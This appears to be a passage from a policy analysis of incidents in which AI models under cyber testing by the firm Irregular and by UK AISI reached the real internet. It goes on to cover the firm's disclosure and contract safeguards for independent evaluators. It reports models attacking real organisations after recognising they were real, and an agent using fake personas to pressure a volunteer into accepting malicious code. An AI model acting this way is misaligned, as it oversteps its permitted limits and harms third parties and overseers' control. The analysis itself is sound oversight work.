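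Anthropic says it found the problem after OpenAI's Hugging Face announcement led it to search its records, and that neither company had known about the open connection before then. Irregular is vaguer, writing that it identified the problem "as part of our review" and contained it "after working with one of our customers". A Hebrew-language report in Globes, *המודלים השתוללו ואלופי הדיבייט מת"א תפסו כותרות ראשיות בעולם*, describes the discovery from inside the firm. It says an unexpected sign turned up in a mass of test data during a busy period, and Irregular and the labs spent days working out what it meant.

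Anthropic's account is more convincing because it gives dates and is consistent with Irregular's mention of a customer. But Irregular told OpenAI, Meta and Google about their own incidents, so it seems to have found those incidents once it knew what to look for.

The starting date has also changed. Anthropic first said its earliest incidents were in April. In August, while gathering records for METR, it noticed that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained the January break-in. The May date Constantin gives for the incidents is correct only for Google's. OpenAI and Irregular have not published dates for the break-ins they describe. Irregular's tests therefore failed to contain models, at least some of the time, over four months or more.

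Irregular and Anthropic disagree most clearly about whether this was one incident or several. Irregular writes that the problem "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the clients' announcements do not concern "materially separate incidents". Anthropic writes that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The companies may mean different things by "scenario", but in its report Irregular explains only the attacks that followed from the shared name and does not mention the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets.

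All the cases involved the same fault, the open connection, so Irregular can fairly call them the same underlying issue, but they were still separate incidents.

The developers' statements add up to at least nine breached organisations: four or more for Anthropic, three for Google, and one each for OpenAI and Meta. The true number may be lower, because Irregular says several clients' models attacked the same domain. Irregular is probably the only company with enough records to remove the duplicates.

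### The report of 14 August

Irregular published its own account 18 days after Anthropic notified it. In the summary, the firm says it waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" out of respect for their processes. But Google had not commented publicly, and Irregular had told Google about Gemini two weeks earlier. Later in the account, Irregular writes that the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures, which is accurate. Anyone who relied on the summary would have concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected.

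A week earlier, Irregular had handled the same subject more carefully. When a reporter asked whether the problem had affected other clients, a spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing and that the firm could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). That answer protected Google without misleading anyone. The August summary misled people by using the word "all", which Irregular could have left out without naming Google. The firm may have thought there was nothing to wait for because Google had no plans to comment, or whoever wrote the summary may have made a mistake.

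The report also does not give the total number of incidents. Its only figure is that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and it does not say how many simulations Irregular ran. That rate would allow up to four incidents in 50,000 simulations, or up to 99 in a million.

Irregular had good reason to be cautious about publishing a count of incidents, since its audit was unfinished and such counts are hard to get right. Anthropic, a far larger company, missed an incident when it first reviewed 141,006 runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely before concluding that there were only four serious cases. But Anthropic had published a provisional count in July and corrected it six weeks later, and Irregular could have done the same.

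Security specialists harshly criticized the report. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said it contained "a lot of marketing spin". He noted that Irregular gives three explanations for the shared name: its staff overlooked the real domain, the domain was obscure, and new domains appear all the time. He thinks only one can be the real cause, and the report doesn't specify which. He also objected to Irregular's statement that it had no evidence of breaches at a "customer", because its customers are the AI developers. A hurried reader could take the statement to mean that nobody had lost data.

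Some of the criticism goes too far. Woodward argued that Irregular contradicted itself by calling the breaches one issue while linking internet access to many incidents at multiple organisations. But the second statement seems to cover the whole industry, including incidents that did not involve Irregular, so the two are compatible. The Record writes that Irregular did not say whether the victims had been told, but the report states that the firm had made sure they were. Woodward's complaint that outsiders could not disprove anything in the report is also a little too strong, since they can compare the claim about a single scenario with Anthropic's account.

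### Lahav's explanation and the promised white paper

On 3 November, Lahav told a conference in London that the break-ins resulted from human error and time pressure. He said the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended" because of a misunderstanding, and that the models had not defeated any safeguards. He called the fix "very straightforward" and said the firm had solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". The break-ins were spread over months, so he presumably meant the day Irregular learned of them.

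Bloomberg noted that Lahav had still disclosed few technical details, and that his 11,000-word August post had not covered them either. All four clients had commented publicly more than six weeks before he spoke, so Irregular could no longer explain its lack of detail by saying it was waiting for them.

Lahav's mention of time pressure suggests another way working for developers may have mattered. Irregular's usual turnaround of two or three days leaves little time to check every connection. He did not say who set those deadlines, but if clients set them to suit their release dates, the commercial relationship helped cause the accident itself.

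In early August, Irregular promised to write a white paper on running cyber tests safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. So far there is no public sign of the paper or of an official inquiry into Irregular. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. But this agreement covers only one of the four clients, so it will not produce the missing total across all four.

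### The UK institute's incident

UK AISI, which no developer pays, had its own incident at almost the same time. It reported 19 unauthorised actions, which came from ten of the 122 runs of a single hacking exercise. In the most serious case, an agent created several fake people online and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project, but the volunteer refused.

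| | Irregular | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Known period | January to May, at least | 25 to 28 July |
| How the problem came to light | Anthropic searched old records | The institute's own security alarm |
| Time until it published its own account | 18 days after Anthropic's notice | 7 days after the alarm |
| Total | Not published | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
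| Outside review | None announced by the firm | METR review planned |

In its *Incident Report*, UK AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a badly set-up task had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI's technical report concedes that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 1 October, AISI posted an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

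The institute also named the developers whose models had misbehaved. OpenAI heard about its two cases on 3 August, one day before the institute published them. A contracted tester that gave a client one day's notice of such a post would probably breach its contract.

But the institute had an easier incident to explain than Irregular did. Its own alarm caught the problem within three days, it had only 122 runs to read, and its investigation found no real harm. It could also present the incident as a discovery, writing that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". Irregular had to explain a basic mistake that had gone unnoticed for months, involved live data and affected four competing clients.

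### Competence at containment

The incidents reflect badly on Irregular's ability to contain the models it tests. The seven runs Anthropic identified each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and nobody stopped them. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described keeping models off the internet as a matter of "basic control measures", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

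Irregular replies that break-ins were rare, usually came hundreds of steps into a run, and were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. This explains why an ordinary alarm would not have helped, but checking the internet connection before each test would not have required reading any logs. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve before offering such services.

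The clients share the blame. Anthropic says both companies could have checked the connection and monitored the runs as they happened. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a large security drive in the spring overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic paused its outside cyber tests and resumed them after asking testers to adopt stricter practices. According to an unnamed source cited by Semafor, Irregular cut off internet access for all its tests until it had a new way to contain the models.

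Payment does not explain the containment failure very well, because UK AISI also lost control of its agents without being paid, and so did OpenAI when it ran its own tests. Matt Fredrikson, the head of Gray Swan, thinks the industry's best practices may be out of date. Poor containment is a reason to worry about what happens during Irregular's tests, but it is not evidence that the firm's verdicts are lenient.

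### Duties to clients, victims and the public

Irregular told its clients first, but Globes reports that lawyers for all sides had to work out whether the firm could share the transcripts with the labs. The transcripts included the models' reasoning, and the parties apparently had no agreed rules for handling such data. In its August report, Irregular recommends settling such rules before the next incident.

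The victims needed information most urgently because they had to secure their systems. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of its three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Victims can be warned privately, so a duty to tell them early does not by itself require an early public announcement.

The public also had a claim to know, though a weaker one. Had they been told, other testers could have checked their own connections sooner, and legislators debating how to respond to AI break-ins would have known that Google's model had been involved. Irregular might have met much of this need in late July with a short notice, without naming anyone, that its tests had accidentally given several clients' models internet access.

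If its contracts had terms like those OpenAI published in 2025, Irregular may not have been free to publish even that. Security firms also routinely keep their clients' incidents private, and few companies would hire one that announced them. Confidentiality can explain why Irregular said nothing about Google, but it can't explain a summary that implied every affected client had spoken.

### Whether the earlier scores still stand

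An unplanned internet connection could have distorted Irregular's test results in either direction. A model that looked up information online would score too high, while one that attacked a real company would waste time and score too low. Anthropic's research model, for example, spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. Irregular has published how rarely models attacked outsiders, but not how often they used the connection harmlessly, which matters more for the scores.

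Irregular says the problem arose in one of its most sophisticated sets of tests, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. This sounds like CyScenarioBench, although the firm does not name the suite. Irregular says it disabled the affected evaluation. By September CyScenarioBench had ten scenarios, down from 11, so the firm may have removed the faulty one, but neither Irregular nor OpenAI has confirmed this.

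If that is what happened, removing the scenario alone changes little. GPT-5.6 Sol would have solved either 6 or 7 of 10 scenarios instead of 7 of 11, and neither result would overturn a verdict that Sol was only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. The results would need a larger correction only if the connection had helped or hindered models in many scenarios. Irregular could check this by rerunning the old models on sealed machines.

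The firm's judgment about the models' conduct has held up less well. It wrote in August that the attacks on the real domain did not show "anything particularly notable" about any model's capabilities or behaviour, partly because the site was so poorly protected. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that the company was real.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. It withdrew that explanation on 9 September, after finding that its models had dismissed strong evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

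Anthropic, the client, therefore judged its own models more severely than Irregular, the paid tester, had. The comparison is slightly unfair to Irregular, because its remark concerned only the attacks on one domain, and Anthropic considers Mythos 5's behaviour worse than Opus 4.7's. Anthropic also had an extra month and could examine the models' internal workings. But Irregular did not need special access to see that it was notable to keep attacking a company known to be real.

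### Whether payment caused the silence

Irregular published its report after three clients had spoken, and it did not publicly include Google until Google confirmed its own incidents. Critics can point to this timing, but it is not enough to establish the firm's motive. A firm afraid of losing contracts would behave this way, and so would one simply keeping to a confidentiality agreement.

An unpaid tester could also have signed the same agreement, or kept quiet to protect its future access. The unpaid investigators at OpenAI admitted that concern about future access had affected their report.

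Irregular also had its own reasons to say little. The break-ins may have been offences under computer misuse laws, and Martin reports that neither the firm nor three of its clients answered questions about legal action or contact with the police. A lawyer would probably have advised all of them to avoid technical detail and totals. Legal caution best explains why Lahav was still vague in November, when Irregular no longer had to wait for any client's announcement.

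Irregular blamed its test environment and called the models' behaviour unremarkable, which is one piece of evidence that fits the payment theory better. A firm that cared only about its own reputation might have stressed how far the models had gone, to shift some of the blame to their developers. Irregular's explanation protected its clients and made Irregular look somewhat worse, although it also made the incidents sound like a small mistake with an easy fix.

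The incidents do not seem to have hurt the firm's business. Omer Nevo, its co-founder, said in Globes' *הישראלי שבלב פריצות מודלי ה־AI* that it had lost no clients and was discussing closer ties with them. He gave the interview before Google's disclosure. The clients may have valued Irregular's discretion, or they may have had nowhere else to go for the same tests. Nevo also said that the firm helps train models to be safer, so it risked losing that work as well as its testing fees.

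The comparison with UK AISI is weak evidence that payment affects disclosure, because it covers only one paid tester that disclosed little and one publicly funded tester that disclosed a lot. If payment had no effect and each organisation was equally likely to be the more open one, the paid tester would still be the less open one half the time. The two also differ in many ways besides payment, including the number of clients involved and whether the tester had opened the connection on purpose.

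Irregular's correspondence with Google would be better evidence. If Irregular asked to mention Google's incidents in August and Google refused, the contract explains why the firm stayed silent. If Irregular never asked, it either assumed Google would refuse or didn't want to annoy a client, and its contracts would show how free it was to mention them.

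## Safeguards written into the contract

Irregular may have kept quiet about Google because its contract required it to, and a different contract could have let it speak. Developers and testers can agree on better terms without waiting for a law. Since late 2025, evaluators, researchers and OpenAI have published lists of terms or reporting rules, though they wrote many of them for assessors other than paid cyber firms.

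### The published lists

The earliest list is AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum issued it on 4 December 2025, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conditions as covering access to the model, pay that depends on the findings, and recusal, meaning that anyone with a conflict of interest stays out of the work.

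The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, is stricter but concerns only embedded evaluators. Its signatories ask developers to host several evaluation organisations, give them the access that senior staff have for similar work, and leave them full editorial control. They also ask for narrow non-disclosure agreements and protection from retaliation. The letter later had more than 200 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

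*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* develops similar ideas into detailed contract terms. It leaves out ordinary testing of a finished model before release, because that typically needs only remote access, but most of its terms would fit a cyber firm's contract. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 applies directly to such firms. It covers how to run and report a test, but not fees, editorial control or retaliation.

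METR's proposals mostly concern AI that acts against its developer's wishes. A July 2026 post listed in METR's *Updates* outlines what outside investigators of such behaviour should ask, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. Another proposal, on METR's home page, is about keeping the public better informed of loss-of-control risks. A paid cyber firm could borrow the approach, but neither proposal addresses how much a model helps a human attacker.

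### Money, side business and recusal

A ban on pay that depends on the findings prevents a developer from directly paying for the verdict it wants. Accepting the ban would require little change from the developer, since OpenAI already says it never pays this way. But the red-team firm would still have an incentive to please the developer in the hope of another contract.

AEF-1 also has the evaluator confirm that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over it. That wording clearly excludes a subsidiary, but it may not exclude a firm that gets 60% of its revenue from one developer. A customer that large has no formal control but could put the firm out of business by leaving. A more useful term would require every report to state roughly what share of the tester's revenue comes from the developer and to list any other business between them. Readers could then judge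 the size of the conflict, which they currently cannot do for Irregular. American audit firms already have to describe in writing, before accepting a client and every year afterwards, all relationships that might reasonably bear on their independence.

Recusal deals with the interests of individuals. The critic Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in how AEF-1 handles those interests. The question on AEF-1's checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.

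His best example comes from METR's own disclosures. One of the evaluators on its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer for simultaneous employment was "No", which was correct, and readers learned of the talks only because METR disclosed them separately. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which on its face would cover a job offer. But a busy tester will rely on the checklist, and its yes-or-no question needs rewriting because it misses the most common conflict in a small field.

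*Embedded Assessments* suggests a cooling-off period before evaluators can join a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. It acknowledges that this would make recruiting harder. It also opposes excluding everyone with past ties to a developer, because too few people have the necessary skills.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly bar control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. There is no public sign that Anthropic has any control over the firm. In cyber testing, a rival's stake would push the assessor towards a harsher verdict, whereas the usual worry is leniency.

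### Protection from retaliation

A developer can punish a testing firm for a harsh verdict by suing it, cutting off its access or not hiring it again. *Embedded Assessments* proposes a contractual safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. This is worth having, but a developer is unlikely to sue over the wording of a verdict and much more likely to order fewer tests.

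The open letter therefore also asks for funding mechanisms that keep evaluators confident of their income after unflattering findings. The simplest contractual version is a minimum term with a penalty for leaving early. If a departing client had to pay half the lost fees, the hypothetical firm with four equal clients would have an expected loss of $0.2 million from a harsh verdict, instead of $0.4 million. Softening the verdict would then cost the firm less than delivering it only if the chance of exposure was below 2.5%, instead of 5%.

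The protection weakens as the contract nears its end, because the developer will best remember the firm's latest verdict when deciding whether to renew. Requiring the developer to give written reasons for not renewing would help a little, but it can always cite price.

### Scope, access and the right to reach no conclusion

Fixing the scope and access before testing starts prevents a developer from narrowing a test once the early results look bad. The contract would name the model version, the state of its safeguards, the number of days and the token budget. Nobody can foresee everything a tester will need, so *Embedded Assessments* adds a procedure for requesting more. The developer would grant relevant requests unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to give to the evaluator. When the evaluator is a cyber firm, the published report should include the refusals and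 the reasons for them.

A tester also needs the right to report that the evidence was insufficient. Without that right, a firm that had three days with an early checkpoint will feel obliged to give its client some conclusion, and "we found no ability to attack hardened systems" is the easiest one to write. The contract should set the same fee for an inconclusive report and bar the developer from presenting it as a pass.

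A developer can also ignore a tester's correct findings. *Embedded Assessments* proposes sending findings to a named senior employee, and serious unresolved ones to the board. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, and METR's report described no such procedure. Anthropic still fixed one serious bug within 24 hours, but a tester could not have counted on that.

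### How a definition can undo editorial independence

Consider this invented clause:

> The Tester has full editorial independence over its report. The Tester shall not disclose Confidential Information without the Developer's written consent. "Confidential Information" means all non-public information about the Developer, its models or this Agreement, including model outputs and anything the Tester produces in the course of the work.

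Suppose the tester then writes: "The model completed nine of ten attack scenarios. We judge it a serious danger to hospitals. The developer removed two paragraphs from this report." The tester needs the developer's consent to share each of these sentences, because the score summarises model outputs, the judgment is something the tester produced, and the removal is non-public information about the developer. The clause's third sentence therefore lets the developer withhold the tester's findings from readers, even though its first sentence prohibits anyone from changing the tester's words.

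The clause is only slightly broader than real terms. OpenAI's published supplier terms of 2025 also define the tester's own work product as confidential.

The parties could repair the clause by replacing "all non-public information" with a closed list and stating that the tester's scores, judgment and reasons are never confidential. The open letter limits redaction to protecting critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. That works for most evaluations, but in cyber testing nearly every worrying finding involves security. A cyber contract should therefore allow security redactions only for details that would help someone carry out an attack, such as the location of an unpatched flaw, and lift them once users have the patch.

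A deadline stops the developer from suppressing a report by reviewing it slowly. If the developer has ten working days to mark passages and marks none, the tester publishes the report. The deadline for publishing a hazard judgment should fall before the model's release, or on the same day at the latest, because customers and defenders need the judgment when they decide how to respond.

Public notice of redactions lets readers know that something is missing. *Embedded Assessments* recommends that evaluators also state whether the cuts affect their conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. METR noted that some supporting context was missing but did not mark each omission, so readers can't tell which claims the cuts affect.

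The paper also discusses a weaker option, an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings as long as it still discloses the purpose and dates of the test. This is better than total secrecy because readers who see that a developer used the clause can suspect that the findings were bad. The paper nonetheless concludes that developers should not be able to block publication at all.

### Rules for the hazard judgment

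Most of these terms protect the tester's freedom to reach a judgment and publish it, but they do little to make the judgment easier to check. OpenAI's playbook comes closest to doing that. It distinguishes an evaluation (a particular test) from an assessment (a broader judgment about whether the evidence supports a claim), but its reporting list is mainly about tests.

The playbook sorts the claims behind tests into three kinds: that a model can do something when a tester tries hard to bring it out, that one model outperforms another under the same conditions, or that safeguards withstand attack. Irregular's conclusion that Sol was slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 is a comparison, while its conclusion that Astra could endanger real systems is a claim about capability. If firms had to state in every report which kind of claim they were making, readers would be less likely to treat these two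 conclusions as points on one scale.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a related idea for models that covertly work against their developers. The developer states a safety claim, and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it. In cyber testing, OpenAI might claim that a model is below Critical because it cannot build a working attack on a fully defended browser, and the tester would try to get it to build one. The result would be direct evidence of whether the model reaches that threshold, which Irregular's results mostly have not been.

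Cyber contracts could add four rules for the judgment itself.

Before testing, the tester writes down which results would justify which wording in its report. For example, it might decide to write "significant help to a moderately skilled attacker" if the model completes at least three of ten scenarios that such a person could not finish in a week with public tools. This stops the tester from choosing milder wording after seeing a score that will upset its client. The tester can prove that it did not change the criteria later by publishing a cryptographic hash of the document before testing. The hash is a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text. The criteria will sometimes prove foolish because models succeed in ways nobody expected, so the tester should be free to depart from them if it explains why.

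**Reasons and confidence.** The contract would require every report to state the assumed attacker, the baseline, and the share of laboratory successes that the tester expects to carry over to real targets. If Irregular had used the same headings for every model, readers would have easily seen that its verdicts on Sol and Astra no longer specified the attacker's skill. Testers can give uncertain estimates as ranges. If a model completes five of ten scenarios that a novice could not complete alone, and the tester thinks 10% to 60% of such successes would carry over, the estimate is 5 to 30 extra break-ins per 100 attempts. That range is wide, but readers can dispute it more easily than a verdict of "limited".

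The contract can require the firm's report to record dissent. If two of six analysts think the verdict is too mild, for example, the report would say so and give their reasons. Otherwise, a manager worried about the client could settle the disagreement without any record of it. The open letter similarly asks that evaluators be free to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. Small firms may find it hard to get real dissent because everyone knows who the client is, but leaving out the dissenters' names would help.

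The contract can require a **blind second judgment**, in which another team receives a random sample of the same transcripts without the client's name, the model's name or the first team's verdict, and writes its own verdict. The main reason to want this is that court experts scored the same offenders differently depending on who had hired them. Someone other than the client should draw the sample, since a client could pick uneventful transcripts.

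Honest specialists often disagree, so one disagreement between the two teams would not prove that payment biases the hired team, but a consistent pattern would be informative. Suppose the teams judge 20 models and differ on six. If payment has no effect, the hired team should be milder about half the time, and the chance that it is milder all six times is (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. At Irregular's rate of publication, one firm would need around six years to reach 20 verdicts, but several firms could reach that number much sooner by pooling their results.

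The second team would cost money and expose dangerous material to more people. It also couldn't detect weak elicitation, because it would read only transcripts of the first team's attacks. Even so, it is a fair substitute for replication, which private tasks rule out. Canada's government, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, wants evaluators to maximise transparency by default, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. A cyber firm that published its tasks so others could repeat its evaluation would spoil them.

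### Notice of incidents

Cyber tests can injure people who have no part in the contract. *Embedded Assessments* has the developer notify evaluators when something goes wrong inside the company, but a cyber tester also needs duties of its own, since the accident may happen on its machines. The contract could set them out like this:

| Who learns | Deadline after discovery | What they learn | What happened in the Irregular case |
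|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 24 hours | What the model reached, took or changed | Anthropic had reached two of its three when it published, three days after first notifying them |
| The client whose model was involved | 24 hours | The affected runs and transcripts | Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic |
| The tester's other clients | 72 hours | The fault, so that they can search their own records | Irregular told Meta and Google by the end of July |
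| The public | 7 days | The fault and a provisional count, with corrections later | Irregular published after 18 days, without a total |

The deadlines are only suggestions, but UK AISI managed to publish within seven days. Under this clause, the public would have known by 3 August that the fault affected several developers' models, but Google did not confirm its incidents until 18 September.

A firm has to word the public notice carefully. Reporters already knew of four big developers that used Irregular, so a statement that "four clients" were affected would nearly have identified Google. A firm could avoid this problem by having every client agree in advance to be named after a break-in. They could discuss this much more calmly before one happens.

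A safe harbour helps testers less when they report that a model entered another company's database than when they publish a harsh verdict. The developer can promise not to sue, but it cannot bind that company or a prosecutor. Lawyers will keep advising testers to say little, but a fixed duty to publish at least gives testers a reason to disclose the incident anyway.

Attackers may also target the testers. METR voluntarily reported in August 2026 that someone had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and that attackers had later probed its systems. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Contracts should require cyber firms that hold unreleased models and details of unpatched flaws to announce such incidents too.

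### Who has adopted the terms

The Forum's letter lists three early uses of AEF-1: a mental health evaluation by Transluce, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and SecureBio's principles. None of the three organisations is a commercial cyber firm. Developers have accepted some of the letter's conditions in their autumn agreements with embedded evaluators, but those agreements do not cover most paid cyber testing.

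Developers promise much less in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for it "when available and feasible". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the heads of six companies signed a White House document in September 2026 that includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR also found that evaluators work without uniform rules and in a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess.

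### Why voluntary terms are weak

A firm that insists on safeguards can lose the contract to one that doesn't. Suppose six firms can test a model, and each has an 80% chance of refusing a contract that lets the developer block publication. If they decide independently, the chance that all six refuse is 0.8^6, or about 26%, so the developer has a 74% chance of finding at least one that will sign. Even if each firm had a 90% chance of refusing, the developer would still have a 47% chance of finding one.

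A shared standard can improve these odds because the firms no longer decide independently. A firm can tell a client that it has committed to AEF-1, and the client will hear the same from the firm's competitors. This works best while there are few firms, as there are now in cyber testing. Irregular kept its clients after embarrassing all four of them, which suggests that it could have won better terms by asking. But investment in the field is growing quickly, and a new firm with no reputation to protect would have a strong incentive to offer developers an easier contract.

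Enforcement is also a problem because only the developer and the tester can hold each other to the contract. If the developer blocks a report that it promised to let through, the tester has to sue its own customer, and readers who never saw the report have no rights in the matter. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said "the problem, as always, is money" in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

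The easiest improvement is for developers and testers to publish the contract terms. In a few lines of the system card, the developer could state whether it had an approval right, what access it refused and whether the tester could disclose redactions. A developer could still replace a strict tester with a compliant one, but readers comparing the two system cards would see that the terms had changed along with the firm.

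## Safeguards that take appointment, payment or inspection away from the developer

Even a strong contract leaves the developer free to hire a different tester for its next model. To change that, an outside body has to choose the testers, pay them or check their work. No single design addresses every part of the argument from incentives: the developer picks the tester, the tester needs the developer's money and models, outsiders cannot check the verdict, and the developer prefers a mild one.

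### A levy and a pooled fund

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* has the fullest plan for a common fund. Its writers belong to a foundation for independent evaluation, so they have an interest in seeing such work funded. The law would require developers to pay into the fund in advance, on a sliding scale. An administrator governed by neither developers nor testers would then hire the testers and pay them in stages, when they finish collecting data, hand over their evidence and submit the final assessment. The administrator doesn't need to see the findings, so it can't reward favourable ones. The plan also rules out paying testers more for finding more failures, because that would bias their assessments towards alarm.

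A tester paid by a fund doesn't need the developer's money, but still needs access to the developer's models. The fund will also last only if developers have to contribute. For example, Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, through a trust that started with $130 million for six years. The trust is irrevocable, but the board still depends on Meta to add more money.

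The paper's examples of compulsory payment are stronger but fit less well. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 towards the government's review of their clinical trials, and listed companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. But the drug reviewers are government staff, and listed companies still hire their own auditors. The closest precedent for a fund that pays private assessors is the Gujarat experiment, where false reports fell sharply, but it changed who chose the auditors as well as how they were paid.

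The cost would be modest by the industry's standards. Leading developers each release a model about every two months, according to the same paper, so four of them would need about 24 tests a year. At an assumed $1 million per test, with a fifth of the tests repeated, the fund would need about $29 million a year. Anthropic alone plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in evaluation capacity.

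Speed is a bigger problem, because inviting bids for every model could easily take the administrator longer than the two or three days that Irregular usually spends on a round of tests. Standing contracts would help, with several firms approved for a year and available at short notice. An annual budget is also poorly suited to unexpected expenses, such as a test that turns out to need several unpublished flaws at up to $100,000 each.

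*Frontier AI Auditing* lists other possible payers, including insurers and businesses that use AI in risky settings. It favours looking closely at insurers because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. It does not yet recommend any of these payment arrangements because there is little evidence on how well they work. Insurers look less suitable for cyber misuse than for other dangers. If a criminal uses a model to break into a stranger's network, the developer's insurer loses money only if the developer has to compensate the stranger.

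### Choosing the tester by committee, by lot or in rotation

The plan for a common fund also takes the choice of tester away from the developer. Firms submit a proposal stating the test's question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they will need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms first rejects firms that lack the skill, staff or security for the job, then compares prices. If several firms remain, it rotates the work among them or lets them compete. The developer may object to a firm because of a documented conflict of interest or a gap in the firm's qualifications, but it can't pick a replacement.

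A lottery would be harder to influence than a committee, because firms could not improve their chance of the next job by pleasing anyone and ministers could not ask for a friendlier tester. But a lottery might assign specialists in web applications to test a model's ability to attack phones. As a compromise, the committee could shortlist firms by skill and then pick one at random.

Either method changes the calculation for the hypothetical firm with four equal clients, which expected to lose $0.4 million by reporting a danger. If none of the clients can drop the firm, the expected loss is zero, and the firm has no financial reason to soften its verdict, however small the chance of exposure.

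The main drawback is the risk of a leak, because a developer would have to give an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, to a firm it did not choose and may not trust. Under the plan, the body that approves testers would first check their physical security and cybersecurity. Testers could also work in a controlled environment that limits what they can copy or keep. These protections would reduce the risk, but the developer would still have less confidence in the tester than in a firm it has used for years.

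Rotation is weaker than assignment because the developer still chooses the firm, though from a shorter list. A firm in its last permitted year can't expect another contract from that client, but it still wants work from other developers. If a harsh verdict gives each of the other three developers a 5% chance of leaving, the hypothetical firm still expects to lose $0.3 million. Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even though the state already had a three-year limit.

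Rotation would also interrupt comparisons between models, since a new firm would lack the old one's private tasks and earlier results. Both firms could test one model before the handover, which would preserve the comparison but require an extra test.

### Licences and repeat tests

Licensed testers risk losing their licence as well as their clients. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes an oversight body that would approve firms for particular kinds of work, so a firm licensed to test AI tutors could not assess cyber capabilities. The body would review each firm's conflicts of interest, security and reports, and could withdraw its approval. This could deter misconduct by a firm whose clients would not punish it. S&P and Moody's kept their leading positions after settling cases over inflated ratings, but a tester that lost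 its licence could not rely on its customers' loyalty.

The paper also proposes barring testers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. American law has placed similar restrictions on financial auditors since 2002. To comply, Irregular would have to give up an existing or planned part of its business.

A licence doesn't make a softened verdict easier to detect, so the oversight body would review a random sample of tests, along with the most consequential ones and any that attracted credible complaints. A reserved part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original tester could veto. The body would accept a report, accept it with corrections or call it materially deficient. A firm with serious or repeated failures could not get new work while the body reviewed its licence.

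How often the body needs to repeat tests depends on how reliably the second team recognises a softened verdict. The hypothetical firm with four clients gains by softening a verdict if the chance of exposure is below 5%. If the body repeats 20% of tests and the second team recognises softening half of the time, the chance of exposure is 10% and the firm does not gain. If the second team recognises softening only one time in ten, the chance falls to 2% and the firm gains again. Making every tester state in advance which results justify which wording in the verdict would help more than repeating more tests.

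Another way to check comes from forensic laboratories. The paper suggests that, where feasible, assessors should handle simulated cases mixed in with their ordinary work, without knowing which are simulated. A cyber regulator could measure a model's abilities, then send the model to a firm as if it were a client's new release. The regulator would need to borrow an unreleased checkpoint from a developer, since an experienced firm would probably recognise a model already on the market.

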